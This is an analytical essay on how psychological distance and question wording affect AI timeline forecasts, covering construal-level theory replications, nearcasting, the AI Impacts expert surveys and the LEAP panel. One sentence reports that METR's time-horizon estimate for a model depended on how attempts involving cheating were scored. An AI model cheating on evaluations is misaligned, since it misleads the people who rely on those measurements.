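It is also not always clear which evidence about AI counts as abstract. A doubling time of 129 days with a 95% interval is a general trend, but also a specific number that depends on METR's choice of tasks. "AI can now do real mathematics" is a vague, general thought that might come from a single result. Trope and Liberman define high-level features by how central they are to an event, not by how many observations they summarise. Using the theory to predict how forecasters will weigh a trend against a result therefore requires assuming that the trend is more central.

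### Experiments on weighing evidence

In the experiment closest to the choice facing an AI forecaster, Henderson, Fujita, Trope and Liberman (2006) showed New York University students graphs of things like the average number of photocopies per student from 1999 to 2004. Each graph showed a clear upward or downward trend until the final year, which broke it. The students then judged whether 2005 would follow the trend or the recent exception. Students who thought the data came from the university's campus in Florence relied more on the trend than those who thought it came from their own campus in Manhattan.

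The distance here was in space rather than time, which is an advantage because both groups were predicting one year ahead from the same kind of graph. The Florence group therefore couldn't give the exception less weight for the usual reason, that a single year is weak evidence about the distant future. But students may have known, or thought they knew, why things had changed on their own campus, which would be a legitimate reason to give the exception more weight.

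Ledgerwood, Wakslak and Wang reported a similar pattern for distance in time in 2010. They compared aggregate information about a product, such as the average of many buyers' ratings, with one individual's opinion. People gave more weight to the aggregate in distant decisions and to the individual's opinion in near ones. An average of many ratings is normally better evidence than one opinion regardless of when the purchase takes place, so if anyone was making a mistake, it may have been the people deciding about the near future. The equivalent in AI forecasting would be someone who overreacts to this month's model when predicting next year's but reasons well about 2045.

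Trope and Liberman describe another experiment that is harder to explain as good reasoning. A few months before Israel withdrew from Lebanon in May 2000, they and their colleague Nussbaum gave students an essay arguing for withdrawal. Some students believed the writer had been free to express any opinion, while others believed the writer had been ordered to argue for withdrawal. The students then judged how likely the writer was to support withdrawal in other situations, such as by going to a rally, either the next day or a year later.

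When asked about the next day, students sensibly predicted more moderate support if they thought the writer had been told which position to take, but when asked about a year later, they predicted strong support either way. An assigned essay is no better evidence of its writer's beliefs after a year, so rational weighting can't easily explain this result.

Something similar could happen with AI results, many of which depend on special conditions. For example, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating. A forecaster thinking about next quarter would want to know which scoring rule to believe, while one thinking about 2040 might remember only that AI had done something remarkable. So distance doesn't necessarily make people ignore individual cases. They may favor a trend over a case that conflicts with it, but if the case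 is the main thing they have in mind, they may forget its circumstances and read too much into it.

### Experiments on confidence

Nussbaum, Liberman and Trope (2006), in *Predicting the near and distant future*, ran four studies of how confident people are in their predictions. In the first, people used a theory to predict the results of psychology experiments, and they were more confident when the experiments were due to take place further in the future. This is strange, because a psychological theory that is true next year is presumably also true tomorrow. If anything, people should be less confident about later experiments, because there is more time for something unexpected to happen.

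In the other three studies, people predicted how well they would do on tests. When the test was further off, they disregarded the question format, such as multiple choice, and relied on how much they thought they knew about the subject. The format matters just as much next year as it does today, although people with more time might expect to prepare for it.

Nussbaum and colleagues found that people were more confident in predictions about the distant future than the near future when abstract information implied the outcome. This doesn't show that people are overconfident about the distant future in general. By analogy, forecasters might be especially confident that enough computing power will eventually produce human-level AI, because that claim follows from a general theory. There is no reason to expect them to be as confident about which company will get there or which benchmark AI will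 solve first, because no general theory implies an answer.

In another of Trope and Liberman's experiments, participants said how many hours they would spend on activities such as studying, watching television and paid work, either next week or in a week a year from now. They planned 67.5 hours of activities for next week and 81.5 hours for the week a year away. For next week, people who planned more academic work planned less of everything else (a correlation of −0.42). For the distant week the correlation was 0.09, as if spending more time on one activity did not leave less for the others.

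An AI forecaster could make the same mistake by separately projecting growth in training runs, experiments and AI users, without noticing that all three need the same chips. This is only an analogy, since planning your own week is quite different from forecasting a technology, but it is a reason to check whether the separate trends in a long-range forecast can all continue at once.

### The multi-lab replication

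All of these experiments assume that distance makes people think more abstractly. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 11,775 participants in 78 labs across 27 countries and regions. It was a registered report, so reviewers assessed the plan before the labs collected any data.

The labs used a questionnaire called the Behavior Identification Form, in which people choose between two descriptions of everyday activities. For "locking a door", the concrete description is "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract one is "securing the house". The more often someone chooses the abstract description, the higher their construal level.

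The labs tested distance in time by repeating a 1998 experiment by Liberman and Trope in which participants imagined doing 19 activities either tomorrow or next year. They tested distance in space by repeating a 2006 experiment by Fujita and others in which participants imagined moving to a nearby or faraway apartment. Calderon and colleagues couldn't find suitable experiments to repeat for social distance or likelihood, so they adapted the same method.

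The table gives the results as Cohen's d, the difference between the distant and near groups in standard deviations. A positive number means the distant group was more abstract, as the theory predicts.

| Distance | Near and distant versions | Original effect | Effect in the replication | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow or next year | 0.92 (32 people) | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
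| Space | An apartment near home or in a faraway city | 0.55 (68 people) | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Social | A person similar or dissimilar to you | None to repeat | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |
| Likelihood | A friend with a 95% or 5% chance of moving house | None to repeat | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

With an effect of 0.92, a person picked at random from the distant group will think more abstractly than one picked from the near group about 74% of the time. With an effect of 0.08, the figure is about 52%. On average, people thinking about next year chose 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, and people thinking about tomorrow chose 9.09.

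This small effect appeared in only five of the 19 activities, and another five showed a clear effect in the opposite direction. When Calderon and colleagues excluded people who couldn't remember which date they had imagined, the estimate stayed at 0.08 but its interval included zero.

The reversed result for social distance came from a flaw in the questionnaire. Abstract descriptions tend to sound nicer than concrete ones, and people choose nicer descriptions for people who resemble them. When the analysis corrected for this, the effect of social distance shrank to almost zero (0.006), and the effect of time rose slightly to 0.12.

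An insensitive test is unlikely to explain the disappointing results. When researchers directly told people to think abstractly or concretely, scores on the questionnaire differed by 1.42 standard deviations. Participants also said that next year felt further away than tomorrow, as expected. Each of the four experiments had a better than 99.9% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call small. The results also varied little between labs, so the effect probably wasn't large at any of them.

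### What happened to the earlier evidence

Before the replication, hundreds of published experiments appeared to support the theory. In 2015 Soderberg and others combined them in two meta-analyses, one on how distance affects abstraction and one on how it further affects judgment and behaviour, and found medium-sized effects in both. In 2024 Maier and others reanalysed the same data with newer methods of correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and leave out negative ones. They estimated that distance's effect on abstraction was close to zero.

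The typical experiment on distance and abstraction had about 70 participants. If the true effect of distance in time is 0.08 standard deviations, an experiment that size would detect it only about one time in twenty, and reliable detection would take almost 5,000 people. With 70 people, the observed difference must be nearly half a standard deviation to count as significant, so any experiment that did detect the effect would greatly overstate it. Maier and others also found far more positive results in the literature than experiments of that size should have produced.

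The problem extends beyond one questionnaire. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies of the theory with 2.5 times as many participants, 6,513 in all. Nineteen failed to replicate, and the average effect was below r = 0.10 (equivalent to a d of about 0.2). This weakens the case for applying the theory to AI more than the multi-lab study does, because the 20 studies were drawn from the literature as a whole.

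In an earlier test of likelihood, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) ran two close replications of experiments from a well-known paper on unlikely events. The replications had 115 and 120 participants, compared with 20 and 34 in the originals, and neither found an effect of likelihood on how abstractly people think. So there is little reason to expect people who think transformative AI is improbable to picture it more abstractly than people who expect it.

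### Defences of the theory

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary published in the same journal as the multi-lab study, defends the theory. According to the commentary, many participants in the replication weren't paying attention, some weren't native speakers of the language they were tested in, and some translations lost the intended meaning. It also describes the manipulations of distance as confusing, weak or mixed up with how pleasant the options sounded. Its reanalysis of some of the data and its new experiment both found an effect of distance in time.

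Some of these criticisms must be partly right, but they can't easily explain a drop from 0.92 to 0.08. In the experiment on time, 21.5% of participants failed the attention question. Even if all of them had ignored the date, an effect of 0.92 would have shrunk only to about 0.7. Language doesn't explain much either, since Calderon and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on country or language.

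The defenders have a good argument that distance in time has some effect. *A case study for optimizing research paradigms* found a significant effect by asking each participant about both near and distant events. This design makes an experiment much more sensitive because it compares each person's answers with their own, which removes differences between people. But participants can see what changes between questions and may guess what the researcher wants.

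This design is also closer to how people forecast AI, because surveys often ask the same person about several dates in one sitting. If distance affects people mainly when near and distant questions appear side by side, it could matter more for AI surveys than the multi-lab study suggests.

A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, discusses weaknesses in how the replication measured abstraction and argues against judging theories simply as successes or failures. That seems fair as general advice, but anyone using construal-level theory to explain a forecast needs to know how large its effects are. The best current estimate is that the effects of distance in time are probably real and very small.

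### From abstraction to prediction

The multi-lab study tested whether distance makes people describe everyday activities more abstractly. Participants did not make predictions or weigh a trend against a recent result, and Calderon and colleagues say that such further effects are outside the study's scope. The study therefore does not directly refute the photocopy experiment or the experiments on confidence.

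An effect of distance on abstraction of only 0.08 standard deviations makes the large effects in the older prediction experiments harder to explain. Construal-level theory proposes that distance makes people think more abstractly, and that abstract thinking then changes how they weigh evidence. Even if a full standard deviation of extra abstraction moved someone's reliance on trends by a full standard deviation, which would be an extraordinarily strong relationship, distance would change reliance on trends through abstraction by only 0.08 standard deviations. Either the older effects were exaggerated, or something other than abstraction caused them, or the questionnaire doesn't measure the kind of abstraction that matters for prediction.

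The last possibility deserves some weight because the Behavior Identification Form measures whether people describe an action by its purpose or by its method, which isn't obviously the same as whether they trust a trend more than its latest data point. Construal-level theory also treats broad categories and causes as abstract, and the form doesn't measure those.

The experiments also covered much shorter periods than AI timelines do. In most of them, a "distant" event was between a few weeks and a year away, which an AI forecaster would consider near. Existing experiments don't show how people think about longer periods. People may treat 2028 and 2050 more differently than they treat tomorrow and next year, because the gap is longer. Or almost all of the shift toward abstract thinking may happen in the first few months, so that 2028 already feels as abstract as 2050.

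### Near mode, far mode and nearcasting

The theory reached people who think about AI partly through the economist Robin Hanson. In a 2008 blog post, *Abstract/Distant Future Bias*, Hanson argued that people thinking about the distant future are too confident, rely too much on trends and theories, and neglect details and variation. In later posts Hanson called the two styles of thinking "near" mode, in which people think about practical details and costs, and "far" mode, in which they think about ideals and simple principles. Hanson suspected that people think in far mode partly to make a good impression on others.

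Hanson's claim goes beyond what the psychological evidence can support. An experiment might show that people rely more on trends when they think about the distant future, but to show that far mode is a bias, you would also need to know how much weight the trends should get and show that people give them more. The replications have weakened even the claim that far mode is a distinct way of thinking triggered by distance.

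In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed "nearcasting", which works in the opposite direction. It means trying to answer strategic questions about transformative AI by assuming that it arrives in a world much like today's. For example, a nearcaster might assume that companies build it soon, with methods like the ones they already use. Karnofsky worked through what an imaginary AI company called Magma should do if it were about to build such a system.

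Nearcasting makes people deal with details that an abstract discussion would skip, such as how an AI company would test its system and what its competitors would be doing. Trope and Liberman recommend a similar approach to other distant events. They note that practice exams and mock interviews force people to treat a distant situation as if it were near, which can stop them from neglecting practical difficulties.

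But a nearcast assumes an early date without providing evidence for one, and people may forget this. Carlsmith found that a vivid demonstration could shift a belief without adding much evidence, and a detailed story about Magma could do the same by making transformative AI feel close. A careful forecaster would use the nearcast to find obstacles and then estimate the date separately. No one appears to have tested whether people who do this forecast AI better.

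Nearcasting is a good idea even if construal-level theory is wrong, because plans that ignore practical details fail for reasons unrelated to psychological distance. Hanson's advice to be suspicious of confident theories about the distant future is also sound either way, because those theories have had fewer chances to be proven wrong.

### Telling construal from rational weighting

If forecasters do rely on trends more for 2050 than for 2028, that alone won't show that construal level has anything to do with it. Suppose a new AI model scores well above the trend, and that on average 80% of such a surprise is still there a year later, 64% after two years, and so on. If the surprise is D, a rational forecaster looking n years ahead should predict

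trend value in year n + 0.8ⁿ × D

Suppose a forecaster is surprised by a new AI model and expects 80% of the surprise to persist from each year to the next. They would adjust their forecast for next year by 80% of the surprise, and their forecast for ten years ahead by about 11%. They would appear to pay close attention to the model when predicting next year and almost ignore it when predicting ten years ahead, as construal-level theory also predicts. The 80% is illustrative, but any figure between 0% and 100% would make the adjustment smaller for more distant years.

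Comparing a panel's near and distant answers, as the LEAP data allow, can't separate the two explanations either. A question about 2050 feels further away than one about 2028, but it also leaves more time for the effects of today's surprises to fade. Asking forecasters to explain their answers wouldn't settle the matter, since someone in far mode could sincerely give the rational justification. The defenders' case for the theory makes the two even harder to separate. According to their commentary, people construe distant things abstractly because higher-level features change less over distance, which is also a good reason for a rational forecaster to rely on those features.

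An experiment could separate the effect of construal level from rational discounting of the latest result by changing how distant the target feels but not how useful that result is. Researchers could show people a series of AI test scores that follow a trend until the last score, which departs from it, and ask for a prediction five steps ahead. Each step would be a week for half of the participants and a year for the other half. The same random process would generate all the scores, and participants would practise on earlier series until they had learned how quickly such departures fade. About 33% of the departure should remain at the fifth step in both groups, so a rational forecaster would give the same answer for five weeks as for five years. If construal level matters, the people predicting five years ahead should stay closer to the trend.

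The researchers should also ask some participants to predict only one step ahead, where 80% of the surprise carries over. Rational forecasters would give the surprise more weight in these predictions, whether the steps were weeks or years. This would show how closely participants follow the evidence, which would help the researchers tell whether a failure to find an effect of felt distance came from participants misunderstanding the task.

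Participants may not believe that a process with yearly steps behaves like one with weekly steps, since more can change in the real world in a year. The practice rounds would help, but probably not completely. As a check, the researchers could repeat the photocopy experiment and change only the stated source of the data, for example by saying the scores came from a laboratory in the participant's own city or one on another continent. The laboratories would be invented, so participants couldn't have local knowledge to explain the surprise.

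The experiment would have to be large. Detecting an effect of 0.2 with 80% power takes nearly 800 people in a simple comparison of two groups, and detecting one of 0.08 takes about 4,900. Few AI experts would be available, so most participants would have to be members of the public.

A cheaper experiment could test separately whether abstract thinking changes forecasts. Researchers would tell one group to think about AI in general terms and another to think about it in concrete detail, then give both groups the same forecasting question, with the same date and the same data. Such instructions have a large effect on abstraction, so if abstraction affects prediction, a few hundred people might be enough to show it. Rational weighting would not explain a difference between the groups' answers, because both would have the same date and evidence. A difference would therefore show that abstraction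 can change an AI forecast, but not that distance makes forecasters think abstractly enough for this to matter.

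## Surveys of AI researchers and the effect of question wording

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has tested how the wording of a question changes AI forecasts. Its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) asks people who publish at leading AI venues when machines will reach various milestones, and randomly gives respondents different versions of the same question. In 2023, one change of wording made a 17-year difference to the date by which researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving, and another made a difference of almost 70 years. No one seems to have tested whether forecasts also depend on how distant a milestone feels.

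### Who takes the survey

AI Impacts has run ESPAI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at six venues, including the big machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. Of those, 2,778 (15%) took the survey.

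The survey's response rate was roughly what one would expect. The median response rate in an analysis of 199 surveys was 26%, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people tend to get about 10%. It matters more whether the people who ignored the invitation think differently from those who accepted it. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people with strong views on AI risk had little extra reason to take part. The team also offered everyone $50 after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey.

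Some bias remains, though the part AI Impacts could measure is small. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than everyone else. A representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date. Sarma and colleagues raise a different worry, that such surveys overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. A higher response rate wouldn't fix that, because people who think AI research is a dead end probably don't publish at NeurIPS and so aren't invited to respond.

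### From three answers to one date

Nobody in the survey simply names a year. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as "10% by 2030, 50% by 2045, 90% by 2090". AI Impacts then fits a gamma distribution to the three points. This is a flexible curve on positive numbers with two parameters, one for its shape and one for its scale, so it usually passes near the three points without hitting all of them. The fitted curve F(t) gives that person's probability that the milestone will have arrived within t years. Finally, AI Impacts averages the curves of all N respondents:

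F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) ÷ N

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. So the 2047 date for HLMI is neither a typical researcher's answer nor the average of researchers' dates.

The method of combining survey responses can change the forecast considerably. Suppose three respondents think the milestone is 50% likely within 10, 20 and 200 years, and each forecast follows the simplest gamma curve, in which the chance that the milestone still hasn't arrived halves every 10, 20 or 200 years respectively. The average of the three curves reaches 50% after about 25 years. Using the middle respondent's probability in each year gives 20 years, and averaging the three dates gives 77 years.

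The choice matters even more for later dates. The middle respondent reaches 90% after 66 years, but the average curve doesn't get there until year 347, because one sceptic out of three can keep it below 90% for centuries. A 90% date taken from the average curve therefore largely reflects the survey's most sceptical respondents.

AI Impacts could have processed the answers differently. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting a curve to each response and combining the curves both require judgment. Adamczewski's code is public, as *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains, so anyone can try other choices on the real answers. Three points determine most of a person's curve over the range they cover, but the data don't determine how much weight to give a sceptic. The mean counts everyone's probabilities equally,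 while the median limits the effect of extreme answers. Which is better depends on whether you think the extreme respondents know something the others don't.

The raw answers also suggest that many respondents found the task hard. In 2023, 196 people gave probabilities that fell over time, as if AI could be more likely to have reached a milestone by 2033 than by 2043. AI Impacts deleted those answers. Some of these people probably misread the question as asking about separate periods, since seven of them gave probabilities that added up to 100%. Other respondents wrote that a milestone would never happen, which the analysts recorded as 100 million years. This does not distort the averaged curves, because each such answer contributes a probability of about zero in every relevant year.

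### The dates in each round

| Survey round | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | Years away | How much later the date for full automation of labor was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | More than 60 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 69 years |

AI Impacts first published the 2022 figure as 2059. Small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060, and that one-year shift is as large as the whole change since 2016. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out that Zhang and others reworded many questions in their 2019 follow-up survey, including the definition of HLMI, so their survey can't provide a comparable figure for the long gap between the first two rounds.

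AI Impacts has since released its paper on the December 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle includes the words "sooner than we thought". The forecast for at least one milestone doesn't seem to have moved earlier. In the 2023 survey, the aggregate forecast gave AI even odds of solving a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050. Todd puts the median estimate in the 2024 survey at about 2054. The two figures may summarise the answers in different ways, so the four-year difference isn't good evidence that the forecast moved later. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, well before either date.

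People often compare these surveys with an older one, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016), a short version of whose results was published in 2014. Its median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. These dates are earlier than those in the first two ESPAI rounds and about the same as those in the 2023 round. But Müller and Bostrom surveyed different people and asked different questions, and the ESPAI results show how much the questions alone can change the answers. The comparison therefore does not show that experts moved their forecasts later after 2014 and then earlier again.

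### HLMI and full automation of labor

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents a question about either HLMI or full automation of labor (FAOL). In 2023, 1,714 answers went into the HLMI forecast and 774 people answered the FAOL question. The aggregate forecast for HLMI was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For FAOL, it was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

If anything, the order should be the other way round. Since HLMI seems to imply FAOL, FAOL should be at least as likely by any given year:

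P(FAOL by year t) ≥ P(HLMI by year t)

The argument that an occupation is more than the tasks it consists of seems too weak to justify a 69-year gap, though Grace and colleagues do call the relationship between occupations and tasks debatable.

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap must come from the questions rather than from differences between the people who answered them. The two sets of questions differ in several ways, and the survey's own data help show which differences matter.

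Respondents may have missed the instruction in both definitions to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and taken FAOL to mean that companies have actually automated every job. But they would then also have to believe that employers would take about seventy years to adopt machines that were already better and cheaper at everything.

Two results seem to count against the explanation that occupations bring physical work to mind and tasks don't. The survey asked separately about installing the electrical wiring in a new house, a physical task, and the aggregate forecast was 17 years. AI Impacts also asked the FAOL group to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by scientists with 77. These jobs are similar to the respondents' own, and very few involve manual labor.

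The HLMI question also asks respondents to suppose that nothing seriously disrupts scientific work, but the FAOL question sets no such condition. FAOL respondents might therefore be allowing for wars or other disasters, but they would have to be very pessimistic for this to explain their later dates. The HLMI curve goes from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, so it is probably at about 30% in 2037. For disruption to reduce that to the FAOL figure of 10%, researchers would have to think there was about a two-in-three chance that a disaster would derail AI research within 14 years, yet they rarely mention such a disaster.

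The remaining difference is what respondents did just before they answered. The HLMI group only read a definition. The FAOL group first estimated when machines could fully replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, and finally said when every job would be automatable.

This is the most plausible explanation. The date of FAOL is by definition the date when the last occupation falls, and the preceding question makes people think about exactly that occupation. The date of HLMI depends just as much on the hardest task, but nothing prompts anyone to look for it, so respondents may picture a machine that is generally smarter than people and forget about the stubborn exceptions. (In terms of construal-level theory, the warm-up questions make people think more concretely, although anything that reminds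 people of obstacles should have a similar effect.)

If that's right, the later date isn't clearly the worse estimate, because the FAOL respondents have thought harder about what "all" means. But dwelling on one difficult job may make it seem harder to automate than it is, especially when the job is your own.

AI Impacts always asks the questions about occupations together with the FAOL definition, so their effects on the gap can't be separated. It could easily settle much of this by asking some people about HLMI after the occupation questions and others about FAOL without them. If the gap depended on the occupation questions, breaking the milestone down into jobs would be the cause. If it depended on the definitions, respondents would have to be reading the two definitions very differently.

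Survey respondents don't seem to have firm opinions about these dates, which would help explain how unpacking can move their answers by decades. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers for FAOL in 2016 were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. These look like the round numbers people choose when they have no particular number in mind. But respondents can't just be answering at random, because the gap between HLMI and FAOL has exceeded sixty years, in the same direction, in all three rounds. They seem to form an opinion on the spot, and the wording reliably pushes it in one direction.

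The choice between the two dates matters because most people who cite the survey cite only one of them. Grace (2022) gave the HLMI date as the headline 2022 result in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* and admitted to "biasedly not including data" from the FAOL question. A writer can use the same survey to argue that researchers expect human-level AI within a working lifetime, by quoting 2047, or that they don't, by quoting 2116.

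### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The second wording experiment keeps the milestone the same and changes only which half of the answer the respondent fills in. Half the respondents get fixed-probability questions: in how many years will there be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI? The other half get fixed-year questions: how likely is HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years? (The other milestones use 50 years in place of 40. That was a mistake in the first survey, which AI Impacts has kept so that the rounds stay comparable.)

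The fixed-probability and fixed-year questions ask for points on the same curve, so they should give the same curve. In the 2023 survey, the fixed-probability group's curve reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, and the fixed-year group's after 34 years, in 2057. Fixed-year questions also produced later dates in earlier rounds. AI Impacts gives the two groups equal weight, and the combined curve crosses 50% in 2047. Neither group gave that date, and it would have been different if AI Impacts had used only one format.

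Each respondent sees only one format throughout, so nobody gets the chance to contradict themselves. But it's easy to see how they would. Imagine a researcher whose answers match the pattern for each group:

| Format | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% in 5 years | 50% in 17 years | 90% in 60 years |
| Fixed years | 10% within 10 years | 30% within 20 years | 55% within 40 years |

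The numbers in this table are invented. Each row is reasonable by itself, but the rows are inconsistent with each other. In the first row, the researcher gives HLMI a 50% chance by year 17, so the chance by year 20 must be at least 50%, but in the second row it is 30%. The researcher also gives HLMI a 10% chance within five years and the same 10% within ten, which would mean it had no chance of arriving between years five and ten.

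It is less clear why asking about fixed years should produce later dates. A fixed-probability question may more or less imply that the milestone will arrive, since it asks for the year when respondents will be 90% sure of it, while a fixed-year question lets them express doubt by giving a low probability for all three years. People may also start from "10 years", feel that this is soon, give a low probability, and then not raise it enough for the later years. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, and they couldn't have found out from the survey.

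Wording can have far larger effects than this on other questions about AI. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. The answers differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other unlikely events. The 17-year difference shows that wording affects AI researchers too, though one would expect it to affect them less because they are more used to numbers and have thought more about AI.

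All this should lower one's confidence in any particular date from the survey, but not in the changes between rounds. AI Impacts kept the questions nearly identical and mixed the formats in the same way each time, so any bias from the wording should be roughly the same in each round.

### The thirteen-year drop

Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved only from 2061 to 2060. The milestone came about seven years closer in six years, which is what should happen when progress is roughly as fast as people expected. Then, in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

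Question wording doesn't explain why the 2023 forecast for HLMI was earlier than the 2022 one. Even the fixed-year group in 2023, the more conservative half, put HLMI 34 years away, which is sooner than the combined 2022 forecast. The expansion from two venues to six doesn't explain the change either, since the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave answers very similar to everyone else's. A change in where respondents were educated would have had too small an effect. Forecasts from researchers educated in Asia differed from the rest by 11 years, so even a 20-point rise in their share would move the date by only about two years.

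New evidence of AI capabilities is the obvious explanation for such a large shift in a distant forecast, but public discussion of AI had also changed. AI Impacts ran the 2022 survey from June to August, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By October 2023 the respondents had also seen GPT-4, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. By then, two widely publicised open letters had warned about AI, and governments had started to discuss regulating it. A researcher whose forecast moved from 2060 to 2047 may have been impressed by GPT-4, or may have noticed that respected colleagues were now giving such dates openly.

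Forecasts for near-term milestones moved much less. The survey covers 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a song that people can't tell from a new Taylor Swift song, and asks each respondent when AI will be able to do four of them. In 2023 the aggregate forecast put most of the 39 tasks less than ten years away. Those expected to take longer included researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper (19 years) and proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals (22 years). Among the 32 tasks also in the 2022 survey, the forecast moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average shift was one year earlier.

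The wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, or by 37%, and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 years to 93, or by 35%. For the individual tasks, the wait shrank by about two years, counting the year that had passed, but most of those waits had been short to begin with. A shorter doubling time would cut every wait by the same percentage, and the survey results look much more like that than like a fixed number of months off every date. This suggests a sensible update rather than an overreaction about the distant future. Researchers as a group responded as if they had learned that AI was progressing faster than they'd thought, and not merely that it was further along.

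Few of them can have done that calculation, and the two similar percentages might be a coincidence. The 11 tasks that moved later don't fit the pattern. But the calculation does mean that a 48-year revision isn't absurd just because it is large.

Other answers hardly changed. AI Impacts also asks how likely it is that technological progress will become explosively faster after HLMI. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median was 20% for two years after HLMI and 80% for thirty years after. Medians of round numbers can hide small shifts, but ChatGPT and its successors apparently changed researchers' views about when HLMI would arrive much more than their views about what would follow. This is roughly what one would expect if their views about what would follow rest on general arguments that a new chatbot doesn't affect.

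The survey mostly collected numbers, so it can't show what respondents were reasoning from. The most relevant question was how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of a given input. Respondents thought that cheaper computing had mattered most and that researchers' effort and better algorithms had mattered least, though they gave all five inputs substantial credit. They therefore have views about the trends behind AI progress, but the survey doesn't show whether they used those views when they answered the question about HLMI. The suspiciously large number of answers of exactly 0% and 100% also suggests that some respondents misunderstood the question about inputs.

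Comparing survey rounds also doesn't reveal who changed their mind, because AI Impacts invites a fresh set of recent authors each time and publishes results for the group. If 40% of respondents expect HLMI within twenty years in one round and 55% do in the next, 15% of researchers may have moved their dates earlier while the rest kept theirs. Or 35% may have moved earlier and 20% later, in which case many researchers responded to the year's news by pushing their dates back. It could also be that no one changed their mind and newcomers with short timelines replaced sceptics who had stopped publishing. Turnover is fast enough to take this possibility seriously, since the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for only five years, but replacement alone probably couldn't produce a 13-year drop in fourteen months. Telling the other two cases apart requires asking the same people twice.

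## Experts, superforecasters and the public compared on one panel

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025, partly to find out how the same people's forecasts change over time. The institute sends panelists five or six questions about AI roughly every month and plans to continue for at least three years. Experts, superforecasters and members of the public all answer the same questions at the same time, which also lets researchers compare how the three groups treat near and distant milestones.

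### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel after its first three surveys, or "waves", in which 339 experts had taken part: 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry staff, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute wanted the kind of people policymakers consult. It found computer scientists through citation counts and top-rated conference papers, and economists through citations, conferences on AI and an existing panel of US economists. It chose industry staff who had worked on leading models or had jobs at well-funded AI companies, and policy researchers from think tanks and similar institutions. Invited experts could also recommend colleagues.

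Of the about 4,000 people on the institute's lists, 280 (7%) had completed a survey. Recommendations presumably supplied most of the other panelists. People who joined were more likely than those invited to have ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI risk (28% compared with 14%), and less likely to work at a top AI lab (8% compared with 18%). The institute corrects for these differences by "raking", which adjusts each person's weight until the weighted group matches the invited group on age, experience, lab membership and several other characteristics. The weights hardly changed the results, which is reassuring, although weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured.

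The 60 superforecasters came from a list kept by the company Good Judgment. Most had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The institute had invited 67, and it doesn't weight the superforecasters' answers.

Most of the 1,400 members of the public had already worked hard on the institute's earlier studies, some of which lasted several weeks. The institute then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education ended with high school, because it had too few of both. It weights the public's answers to match the US population on age, gender, race, income, education and party. But weighting can't correct for the participants' experience with surveys, so the real gap between experts and the public may be wider than the one LEAP finds.

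Experts earn about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8. The institute also awards prizes for accuracy. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with 44 minutes for the median expert and 29 for the median member of the public.

### The same people nine months later

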